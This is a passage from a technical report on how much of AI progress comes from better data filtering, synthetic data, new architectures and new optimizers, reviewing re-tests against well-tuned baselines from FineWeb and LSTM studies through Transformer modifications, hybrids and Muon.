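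Choosing a filter this way takes a lot of compute. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the curators of FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens, used about 80,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train more than 70 models that were identical except for their data. They trained two models for each version of the data, on different random samples, to reduce the influence of luck.

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test candidate training text with less compute, and used it to build the 2025 dataset in Patel and Han's experiment. They trained a nearly finished model on 10 billion more tokens, with the candidate text making up 30 percent of the mixture, rather than training a new model for each candidate. They judged the text good if it improved scores more than the usual mixture did. This reduced the compute for each test from 1,200 chip-hours to about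 110.

Small tests are useful only if their results hold for larger models. Li and colleagues found that they mostly do. Across ten datasets, the scores of models with 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with those of models with 7 billion, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion. But Wang and colleagues report that longer training can reverse a result. FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered part of FineWeb, gave better results than FineWeb on one common-sense test after 8 billion tokens of training. After 380 billion tokens, FineWeb was ahead on that test and several others.

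### Filters matter less as compute grows

Such reversals happen because low-quality text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can learn from it without losing much. A strict filter also leaves less text, so a model with a large compute budget must be trained on the same documents many times.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter, from DataComp-LM, kept 2 percent of the sample. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data as many times as helped. At 15 million parameters, a model trained on the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with models trained on most of the filtered versions. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually did better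 than those trained on any of the five. The larger models also benefited from added documents whose words had been shuffled into random order, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

A filter's compute-equivalent gain therefore shrinks with scale, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows. This fits Sutton's argument well, as the paper's title suggests. It also means Patel and Han's 12-fold figure probably overstates how much the same datasets would help a company training a very large model, as they caution.

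But filtering still helps at the compute budgets companies have used so far. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole 240-trillion-token pool would beat a moderately filtered version only at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. They extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens and tested only dense models. They measured loss, but mention earlier work in which a quality filter improved benchmark scores without improving the loss on high-quality text.

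### Repeating and rewriting text

Developers who run short of good text can loosen their filter, repeat the text they have, or generate more. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that a looser filter is better than too much repetition. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla law and finds that, past a certain number of repeats, extra compute is better used on a larger model. Strong weight decay, a training setting that keeps the weights small, reduced the harm from repetition by about 70 percent. The value of a dataset therefore depends partly on the training algorithm, though this hardly showed in Patel and Han's short runs.

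Synthetic text is usually real web pages that a language model has rewritten. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models. They found that, with a large data budget, training on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than training on web text alone. Rewritten text on its own was no faster than web text, and textbooks invented by a model were notably worse on their own.

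Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used a stricter comparison. They gave a 300-million-parameter model only 200 million tokens of real text and carefully tuned the number of repetitions, so that synthetic text was compared with the best possible use of the original. Adding 32 rewrites of each document gave the same loss as training on 1.48 times as much real text. Splitting each document and inserting generated explanations of how one part leads to the next raised that figure to 1.80.

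Some of this gain could come from distillation. The rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the small model's real text contained. The small model's budget includes none of that training. Kim and colleagues argue that distillation doesn't explain all of the gain, because a student model five times larger benefited more from the same synthetic text, although it had less to learn from the rewriter.

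*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that using a model with 1 billion parameters to rewrite web pages as training data worked about as well as using one with 27 billion. If the model trained on the rewritten text were mainly absorbing the rewriter's knowledge, the larger rewriter should have helped more. The instruction given to the rewriter mattered most. Training on pages turned into mathematics problems with worked solutions gave an average score of 15.3, compared with 13.8 for the best ordinary web dataset and 13.1 for pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. The researchers discovered what worked by trying many versions.

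Synthetic text also shifts compute from training the model to generating its data. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), generating the text took 27 percent of the total compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 19 percent for one with 1.1 billion. Counting only the final training run would attribute the benefit of that compute to better data.

### Scaled input, engineering or algorithm

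Skeptics have a reasonable case for treating data as an input, since companies pay for it, collect more of it every year and can run out of it. Patel argued for this view in *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), an interview with the chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Patel cited an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns experts' judgment into training examples and practice tasks. Greenblatt replied that AI companies probably spend ten to twenty times as much on compute as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5 percent of GDP, but the economy would stop without it.

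That argument is mostly about later stages of training. For pretraining text, the subject of Patel and Han's experiment, Greenblatt considers the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb an algorithmic improvement. Researchers made the newer dataset by learning which existing pages to keep, not by paying experts to write new text, and the filter is a program that anyone can copy. Patel and Han's results support this, since the newer datasets improved their small models without adding more training tokens. The web may also have improved since 2019, though Greenblatt expects that effect to be much smaller. Applying a 2025 filter to pages from 2019 would test that expectation.

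Much of the work also looks like engineering. Li and colleagues gained more from extracting text from web pages more cleanly than from their best classifier, and the cleaner extraction required no ideas about learning.

How better data is classified can change the verdict on the accounting claim. At the tenfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho guesses for Epoch AI, compute's share is only 41 percent, and the claim looks doubtful. If two thirds of the remainder is better data, as in Patel and Han's small runs, and data counts as an input or as engineering, the combined share of compute and data is about 80 percent and the claim holds comfortably. Nobody has measured that two-thirds split at the frontier. Even if a data filter counts as an algorithm, the claim survives in its narrower sense, because it is hard to call the discovery that a Reddit forum beats Wikipedia a new idea about intelligence.

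The self-improvement claim gets weaker support. Greenblatt argues that researchers can improve pretraining data with chips alone, and Patel and Han accept that automated researchers could run such data ablations. The work suits them well because it consists of proposing a filter, training a small model, reading the score and trying again. At 110 chip-hours a test, a thousand chips could evaluate more than 200 filters a day. However, some filters that do best at small scale are beaten at large scale, and most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same source, Common Crawl, which better filters cannot enlarge.

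## New architectures tested against well-tuned baselines

Researchers judge a new architecture much as they judge a data filter, by training models with and without it and comparing the scores. The comparison can mislead if nobody has carefully tuned the older method, which serves as the baseline. Since 2017, several groups have retested published advances, tuning the old methods as carefully as the new ones. Much of the reported progress disappeared, though some held up.

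### How unequal tuning creates a false gain

A network's score depends on its design and its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout. People who invent a method try many settings while getting it to work, but for the baseline they often copy the settings, or just the score, from an older paper.

Suppose two methods are equally good. With randomly chosen settings, each method's accuracy follows a bell curve with a mean of 70 percent and a standard deviation of 3 points. A researcher tries 5 settings for the old method and 50 for the new one, and reports the best result of each. On average, the best of 5 lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, at 73.5 percent, and the best of 50 lies 2.25 above it, at 76.7 percent. The new method therefore seems more than 3 points better. Each of the 55 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the new method wins 50 out of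 55 times, or 91 percent.

Repeating the winning run would not reveal the mistake, because the setting really is a good one and would score well again. Only giving the old method 45 more tries would reveal it. The error can also favor the old method. If the old method gets 50 tries and the new one gets 5, a new method that is truly 3 points better will on average look no better.

### Language models, image generators and image search

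By 2017 the LSTM was twenty years old, and newer designs had overtaken it on standard tests of language modeling. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM with two of them. The first, the recurrent highway network, puts each word through several processing steps before moving on to the next word. The second, NAS, came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, several kinds of dropout and a few other settings for every model. Tuning just one of the LSTMs took about 1,500 trials.

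The table gives results on Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 58 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 58 equally likely words.

| Design | Earlier published perplexity | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
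| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

After tuning, the LSTM went from last place to first. It gained the most, probably because the inventors of the other designs had already tuned theirs. Melis and colleagues call such tuning nearly unavoidable while developing a model. The LSTM also won on a second collection of text, by a wider margin. On a third, it practically tied with the highway network, but the models there trained for only about a tenth as long as the original highway network had.

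The tuned LSTM's performance depended on two recent ideas as well as good settings. It used one table of numbers both to read words and to predict them, and without this sharing its perplexity rose to 63.2. It also used a form of dropout that switches off the same units at every step, and without that its perplexity rose to 64.5. Removing either would have put the LSTM in last place. The re-test therefore moved credit away from the newer architectures, but part of that credit belongs to these two ideas.

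The three designs were also closely related. Google had introduced the Transformer only a month before, and plain LSTMs have performed worse than it at larger scale.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, ran a similar test on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. They compared seven of the many proposed ways to score this contest, using nearly the same architecture for each. They tried 100 random settings for each method on four sets of images, then repeated the best setting 50 times. Reproducing the experiments would take one graphics chip almost seven years.

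"Are GANs Created Equal?" concluded that most variants reach similar quality with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats a version from the original GAN paper. It also plotted each variant's best result against the number of settings tried. A worse variant tested with many settings could beat a better one tested with few.

Their own results support new ideas more than this conclusion suggests. The Wasserstein GAN, whose inventors derived it from a mathematical distance between sets of images, had a better average than the original GAN on all four datasets. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits but large on photographs of faces, where its error score was 41, compared with 55 for the original. A later refinement lowered the score on faces to 30 but did much worse on the digits.

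Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together so that a program can search for them. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that papers in this field had compared methods built on different underlying networks. One widely cited paper from 2017 used ResNet50, while its competitors used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 found a matching bird in 49 percent of searches and GoogleNet in 41 percent. Most papers also picked their settings by checking results on the test images.

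Many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006 that pulls matching pairs of images together and pushes other pairs apart. Some of the low baseline scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a small fraction of the available pairs. The same paper set a key parameter of another old method to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later authors kept citing its numbers instead of running the old methods themselves.

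Musgrave and colleagues then gave 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of automated tuning each. On bird images, the 2006 method had the highest accuracy, 68.1 percent. On images of cars and shop products, the best newer methods beat it by 3 to 4 points, with error ranges that did not overlap. Some progress was real, but it was a small fraction of what the papers had claimed. Both of the newer methods that beat the 2006 method by these margins came from face recognition, a neighboring field that metric-learning papers had left out of their comparisons.

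### An old image network with new training recipes

The ResNet, a 2015 convolutional network with residual connections, was the baseline in vision research for years. New architectures usually came with new training methods, but researchers compared them with the ResNet's original score.

In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues added newer training methods to a 200-layer ResNet one at a time. Its accuracy on the ImageNet test rose from 79.0 to 82.2 percent, and two small design changes from 2018 brought it to 83.4. Training methods accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. The biggest gain, 1.5 points, came from reducing one number, the weight decay. But this helped only because other new methods were already preventing the network from memorizing its training images. Without those methods, longer training lowered accuracy.

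In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) did the same for the more common 50-layer version and raised its accuracy from 75.3 to 80.4 percent. Compute explains part of the gain, since the best recipe passes through the training images 600 times, compared with 90 in the original. However, a shorter recipe with 100 passes over smaller images reached 78.1 percent with only a little over half of the original training compute, as estimated from image size and number of passes. So more than half of the 5.1-point gain came from better methods, and the rest took nearly seven times the original compute.

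They also compared this ResNet with DeiT-S, a vision Transformer of about the same size. They developed the best recipe they could for each network, then trained both networks with both recipes:

| Network | ResNet's recipe | Transformer's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 percent | 79.2 percent |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 percent | 80.4 percent |

Each network wins when both are trained with its recipe. Training two designs the same way therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the shared recipe may suit one of them better. If each network uses the recipe developed for it, the Transformer leads by half a point, but chance alone can produce a gap of that size. When Wightman and colleagues trained the same ResNet 100 times with different random seeds, the best run beat the worst by 0.48 points.

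*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested a possible defense of vision Transformers, that their advantage appears only with huge datasets, and found that a convolutional network matched them. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained the NFNet, a convolutional network from 2021, on about 4 billion labeled images and changed only simple settings such as the learning rate. After about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips and some further training on ImageNet, it scored 90.3 to 90.4 percent. Two vision Transformers had scored 90.2 and 90.3 percent, and would have needed an estimated 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours on the same chips.

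The Transformers' scores came from earlier papers that used a slightly different set of images, so the comparison was not fully controlled. The result also depends on the hardware, because Google had optimized the NFNet for these chips. On the previous generation, the NFNet would probably have needed somewhat more time than the Transformers.

Smith and colleagues say their work reinforces Sutton's bitter lesson, because compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model. By that they mean a network that can represent complicated patterns and pass the training signal stably through its layers. But researchers took years to work out how to make very deep networks stable, and the NFNet uses their results. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a convolutional network that caught up with vision Transformers after its designers changed it step by step to resemble one. The vision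 results are therefore strong evidence that attention wasn't necessary, but much weaker evidence that design didn't matter.

### About sixty changes to the Transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer that language researchers had proposed. They implemented them all in one codebase at Google, started from a model with 223 million parameters, and kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation about the same. They measured loss on unseen text, then scores on language understanding, summarization, trivia questions and translation.

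Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small, made the model bigger or slower, or came from the same codebase. To rule out programming mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

The team kept the training settings fixed, with a few exceptions. This prevents a new method from winning through extra tuning, but it favors the standard Transformer, which had already worked well with those settings. The researchers answer that a useful change should not need special settings, and that some of the 40 changes should have happened to suit the shared ones. The ResNet and DeiT-S results weaken this answer. Their experiment with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, is a better response. They tried 25 more configurations, and the best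 one reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.27, still worse than the standard model's 2.18.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with newer proposals and larger models. They added 19 changes to a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained each version on 23 billion tokens, and averaged its scores on 12 tests. They also ran the baseline three times to measure how much the average varied by chance, and found a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. But with 19 comparisons, there is about a 62 percent chance that at least one useless change will pass an ordinary significance test.

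After a correction for this, two changes were better than the baseline and five were clearly worse. One of the two better changes then failed at 3 billion parameters, where training broke down at about the same point in all three attempts. Some of the five worse changes may still be good ideas, since this study also did no separate tuning. Two of them, HyperConnections and AttnRes, had worked for their inventors in much larger models, and the Tencent version of HyperConnections lacked part of the original design.

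Several changes from the two studies did hold up:

| Change | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU and GeGLU | Let one set of signals in a layer control how much of another passes through | Loss of 1.79, against 1.84 for the baseline |
| RMS normalization | Keeps the network's numbers in range with a simpler calculation | Loss of 1.82, against 1.84, and about 5 percent faster |
| Mixture of experts, in two versions | Sends each token through only part of the network | Losses of 1.79 and 1.76, against 1.84, with about 5 percent more arithmetic but three to five times the parameters |
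| Softpick | Ignores earlier positions that would get less than an equal share of attention | 0.9 points better at 1.2 billion parameters and 1.0 at 3 billion |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes the numbers that attention compares | 0.5 points better at 1.2 billion parameters and 1.4 at 3 billion |

QK-Norm missed the strict threshold applied to all 19 changes, but it beat the baseline when Zhao and colleagues compared three runs of each. Their baseline was the current standard design, which includes SwiGLU and RMS normalization.

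### When a small test hides a real gain

The Tencent study's results at 3 billion parameters also give some reason to doubt its title. Training finished at that size for seven changes or combinations of changes that had looked at least slightly better than the baseline at 1.2 billion. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU came first, although its lead in the smaller model had been only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

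All seven leads are measured against the same single run of the larger baseline, so they are not independent. If that run was unlucky, every change looks better than it is. Still, the growing benefit of QK-Norm fits Beren Millidge's argument that such normalization helps stabilize large models but does little for small ones. A team that tested only small models could easily have dropped it.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, had already shown how much the rankings of architectures can change with model size. They trained over 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, another product of automated search, beat the standard Transformer by 0.9 points on a set of language-understanding tests when both were small, but trailed it by 3.2 points at the largest size. The Performer, which replaces attention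 with an approximation that needs less computation, hardly improved with scale. Between two of the middle sizes, its loss fell by 2.7 percent, while the standard Transformer's fell by 8.4 percent.

In most of these reversals, a new design did well at a small size and then disappointed at a larger one. But testing at a single size can also make a good design look bad, as happened with a gated design similar to SwiGLU and GeGLU. On the language-understanding tests, it was 0.5 points ahead of the standard Transformer with about 250 million parameters, 4.0 points behind with 750 million, and 1.4 points ahead with 2.9 billion. Anyone who had tested only the middle size would have rejected gating, which most developers now use. The gated model's loss at that size was lower than the standard model's, so its bad score may have been an accident of the later training on those tests.

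A model can also reach a low loss and still do poorly on tests. In the Tencent study, one replacement for the usual attention formula ended with a loss only 2.4 percent above the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the 12 tests. Besides equal tuning, a reliable comparison therefore needs several model sizes, several random seeds and more than one kind of measurement, and few inventors can afford all of that.

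### State-space models and hybrids

The most serious current rivals to the plain Transformer change how a model stores information about earlier text. State-space models such as Mamba, and related designs that use linear attention, keep a memory of fixed size and train in parallel, as xLSTM does. Standard attention compares every position with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. With a fixed-size memory, it grows in proportion to the length, but the model must compress earlier text and may lose a detail needed later.

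Tests show this weakness fairly consistently. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) reports that pure state-space models struggle with exact retrieval and with complicated tasks they must learn from examples in the prompt. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) introduces an improved form of linear attention but finds that the pure versions still lag behind Transformers on retrieval.

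xLSTM's low loss doesn't necessarily contradict this, because loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens depend on finding one exact detail far back in the text. A model can have a lower average loss and still be worse at looking up a phone number.

Hybrids, which keep attention in some layers, do better. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. A hybrid with attention in only about 7 percent of its layers beat the Transformer by 2.65 points on average over 12 standard tests, while a pure Mamba model fell behind on tasks that required copying from the prompt. In the 2025 work on linear attention, a hybrid also beat a Transformer on average when each had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Moonshot, a Chinese company, reported the same year that its hybrid Kimi Linear beat full attention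 with the same training recipe and could generate text up to six times faster after a million tokens of context.

The inventors of the new designs ran many of these comparisons themselves, so unequal tuning could explain small leads. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026), for example, reports an average of 40.9 percent for its own hybrid and 39.3 for the Transformer, both with 100 million parameters. With 230 million, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points (44.0 against 43.7), which could easily be chance. The Nvidia result is more convincing because the lead is larger and Nvidia had not invented Mamba. But even that training run used only about 1.7×10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3's.

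Hybrids, which mix attention with a fixed-size memory, have nonetheless moved beyond experiments into released models such as Granite 4, Falcon-H1 and Olmo Hybrid. Published evidence suggests that most attention layers can be replaced but that removing all of them still hurts performance. The main benefit so far is that hybrids process long texts more efficiently, which a measure based on training compute largely misses.

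### What a failed modification says about progress

The re-tests support the discovery claim fairly well. Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful improvements among the 40-odd changes in the Google study, and in their own study one of 19 passed both the strict threshold and the test at larger scale. Inventors usually had a reason to expect their method to work, but most of those reasons proved to be poor predictors. Musgrave and colleagues argue that in metric learning, a theory that explains a nonexistent gain must be wrong.

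They support the accounting claim less, because a re-test measures only the change being tested and keeps the rest of the baseline fixed, including the inventions that worked best. The Google team's standard Transformer already had residual connections, attention, and normalization before each block. Five years later, the Tencent team's baseline also had SwiGLU, RMS normalization, and rotary position encoding. Because successful ideas soon become part of the baseline, the ideas left to test are mostly newer or weaker. Their high failure rate is compatible with a few earlier ideas, such as the Transformer, having been very valuable.

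False gains do not necessarily inflate the statistical estimates of algorithmic progress, because those estimates use the results of whole models, and a useless component adds nothing to a model's score even if its paper reported a gain. The re-tests do change how credit is divided within algorithmic progress. In the ResNet's case, credit shifts from new architectures toward training recipes, which combine longer runs and better settings with some real inventions.

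AI systems that search for better architectures will face the same problem on a larger scale. If a system tries 1,000 useless changes and accepts any that pass a 5 percent significance test, it will accept about 50 of them. To avoid this, it must use compute to tune the baseline, repeat runs and check the apparent winners in larger models.

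## New optimizers tested against well-tuned baselines

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred optimizers for deep learning, and several recent papers report that a new one halves the compute needed to train a language model. Most developers kept using AdamW, a version of Adam from 2017, and re-tests suggest they had good reason to. Unequal tuning made many new architectures look better than they were, and it is at least as serious a problem for optimizers, because their results depend heavily on their settings. Muon, a newer optimizer, has held up better than most, and some developers now use it for very large models.

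### What an optimizer does to a weight

Backpropagation calculates a gradient g for each weight w, which shows how fast the loss would rise if the weight increased. SGD moves the weight the opposite way:

w ← w − η × g

The learning rate, η, sets the step size. SGD with momentum replaces g with a running total of recent gradients, so steps in a consistent direction build up and alternating steps cancel out.

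Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square:

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If one weight's gradient is always 1 and another's is always 0.01, SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both equally far because m/√v is 1 in each case. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero while v does not, so Adam hardly moves the weight. AdamW also applies weight decay by shrinking every weight slightly at each step.

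Muon, from 2024, works on a whole grid of weights (a matrix) at once. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, explain the method. The recent gradients of a layer's weights form a matrix M, which one can split into separate directions of change, each with its own strength. In symbols, M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the strengths. A few directions are often much stronger than the rest and would dominate an ordinary step. Muon discards the strengths and keeps the directions:

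W ← W − η × UVᵀ

A direction with strength 0.1 then changes the layer about as much as one with strength 10. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon scales M down and applies a formula five times, each time turning every strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and afterwards stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. Muon updates only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW updates the remaining weights, such as the vocabulary table.

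Shampoo (2018), an older optimizer in the same family, rescales the gradient matrix using statistics from many past steps. If it used only the current step, its update would also be UVᵀ.

### Learning rate, schedule and stopping point

Training is slow if the learning rate is too low, but if the rate is too high, the weights overshoot and the loss may never settle. Developers usually raise the rate during a short warm-up and then lower it to nearly zero. A high rate speeds up early progress but keeps the weights bouncing around a good solution, so the loss falls further once the rate comes down.

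This makes it risky to compare unfinished runs. Suppose two methods each run for 100,000 steps, and the new one finishes in eight hours while the old one takes ten. At the eight-hour mark, the old method's learning rate is still fairly high, so its loss looks poor. If the researcher had planned for the old run to end after eight hours, it might have matched the new one.

### Earlier re-tests

In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) argued that a perfectly tuned Adam cannot do worse than SGD. If ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum. But a well-known 2017 study had found that Adam did worse on several tasks.

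Choi and colleagues repeated one of that study's image-classification experiments. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, as the earlier researchers had, Adam again did worse. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. The ranking therefore depended on which settings the researchers tuned. Across four tasks, the best value of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude, although most papers had left it at its default of 10^(−8).

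Some differences between optimizers remained after tuning. On a Transformer language model, Adam reached the target loss in 60 percent of the steps that SGD with momentum needed, a 1.67-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues later measured the same figure.

In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) found no clear winner in a much larger benchmark of 15 popular optimizers on eight problems. They used four tuning budgets and four learning-rate schedules, for a total of 53,760 runs. Optimizers that did best on one problem often did poorly on another, and trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as carefully tuning one. They warned that the field was "in danger of being drowned by noise". However, all the problems were small, and none used a Transformer, the architecture on which Choi and colleagues had found a clear ranking.

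Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) focused mainly on the stopping point in *No Train No Gain*. They gave each method a fixed budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one chip and timed the learning rate to decay fully by the end. They tested Lion, which an automated search had discovered, and Sophia, whose inventors had reported a twofold speed-up over AdamW. After 24 hours of training, a version of BERT scored 77.9 on a set of language-understanding tasks with AdamW, 71.4 with Lion and 72.3 with Sophia. Sophia showed no speed-up even when the researchers ignored the time its extra calculations took.

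Another result shows why the length of a test matters. Layer stacking trains a shallow network and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. On a different model, layer stacking scored 38.9 after six hours of training, and the baseline scored 34.2. After 24 hours, the baseline was slightly ahead, at 39.5 to 38.9.

### The AlgoPerf competition

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argues that progress on training methods had stalled because nobody had a convincing way to compare them. It introduces AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long a method takes to reach a target accuracy or loss on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams.

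In the main contest, each team submitted one range of settings for all eight tasks. The organizers drew five combinations from it at random, ran them all and scored only the fastest. They did this five times and took the median. These rules gave every method the same small tuning budget and penalized any that needed a lot of tuning.

A version of Shampoo won. On average it took 28 percent less time than the baseline, NadamW, which is Adam with an improved form of momentum, so it was about 1.4 times as fast. Its lead varied widely between tasks. It trained a vision Transformer in less than half the baseline's time, but saved only about 7 percent on translation, the one language task. An entry based on Schedule-Free AdamW, which doesn't need to lower the learning rate over time, was more than twice as fast as Shampoo on translation. Shampoo won because it was reliable, though it was the fastest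 entry on just two of the eight tasks.

A separate contest allowed no outside tuning at all. Only one entry, also based on Schedule-Free AdamW, beat its baseline, by about 8 percent.

AlgoPerf is good evidence that a better optimizer can make training noticeably faster than a properly tuned competitor does. It is weaker evidence about language models, because its tasks are small and mostly involve images, speech, molecules or advertising clicks.

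### Two benchmarks for language models

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, showed that new optimizers had usually been compared against a poorly tuned AdamW. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, even for models with only 100 million parameters. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those papers had claimed for their own methods.

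Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers for several model sizes and amounts of data. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and stopped when no change did. To measure an optimizer's gain over AdamW, they calculated how many training tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same final loss.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were Muon, SOAP and Kron, which all treat weights as matrices. Their speedup over AdamW fell from as much as 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, NadamW did about as well as Muon, and Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but no better average benchmark score (66.98, against 67.15 for AdamW). From a curve fitted to 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but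 they did not train a model that large.

The same month, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) reported a different ranking, based on about 2,900 training runs and 30,000 chip-hours. On models with 720 million parameters, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average to Adam, and MARS, which reduces the noise in the gradients. Muon gave consistent results once it had weight decay, but trailed those two. SOAP beat AdamW under settings common in published code, but lost to it when the researchers used stronger weight decay and let the learning rate fall further.

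Wen and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about Muon to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favors methods that average out noise. With large batches there is less noise, and Muon benefits more from equalizing directions. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Batch sizes were more similar in the larger experiments, but Wen and colleagues searched a wider range of learning rates and tuned Muon's rate separately for different parts of the network.

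### The case for Muon

The strongest claims for Muon come from Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, which reports that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52 percent of the compute, a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency. Moonshot's researchers compared the two on five models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They tuned the settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon, which should have favored AdamW, if anything.

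Moonshot had to change Muon to get this result. In the original version, some weights kept growing during long runs, and the advantage over AdamW shrank. Moonshot fixed this by adding weight decay. It also scaled each update to the shape of its matrix, because Muon's steps are otherwise too small for large matrices and too large for small ones.

The published curves suggest that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks slowly as compute grows. Liu and colleagues fitted a loss of 2.506 × C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608 × C^(−0.054) for AdamW. AdamW's curve is slightly steeper, so by the same algebra as for the LSTM and the Transformer, each tenfold increase in compute reduces Muon's advantage by about 8 percent. At the scale of DeepSeek-V3, about 3×10^24 FLOP, AdamW would still need about 1.4 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss. This is a very long extrapolation, and rounding in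 the exponents alone could put the figure anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.7.

Moonshot also trained two larger models that differed only in the optimizer. Each was a mixture of experts with about 15 billion parameters, 2.2 billion of them used for each token. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon model scored 37.2 on a programming test, compared with 29.3 for AdamW, and 19.8 on hard mathematics problems, compared with 16.1. They nearly tied on MMLU, at 60.4 and 60.2, and AdamW led by two points on a set of reasoning tasks. But the researchers tested both models partway through training, before the learning rate had fully decayed. Wen and colleagues cite Moonshot's work as an example of this practice and show that the ranking of optimizers can change during the final decay.

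Developers have since used Muon at much larger scale. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with a variant of Muon. GLM-5, another large open model, also used Muon, according to a news report by Anderson (2026), *NVIDIA Megatron Boosts LLM Training With Muon Optimizer*. These choices are meaningful evidence for Muon, since a bad optimizer could ruin a very expensive run. They do not show how large the gain is, because nobody has published a version of Kimi K2 trained with AdamW for comparison.

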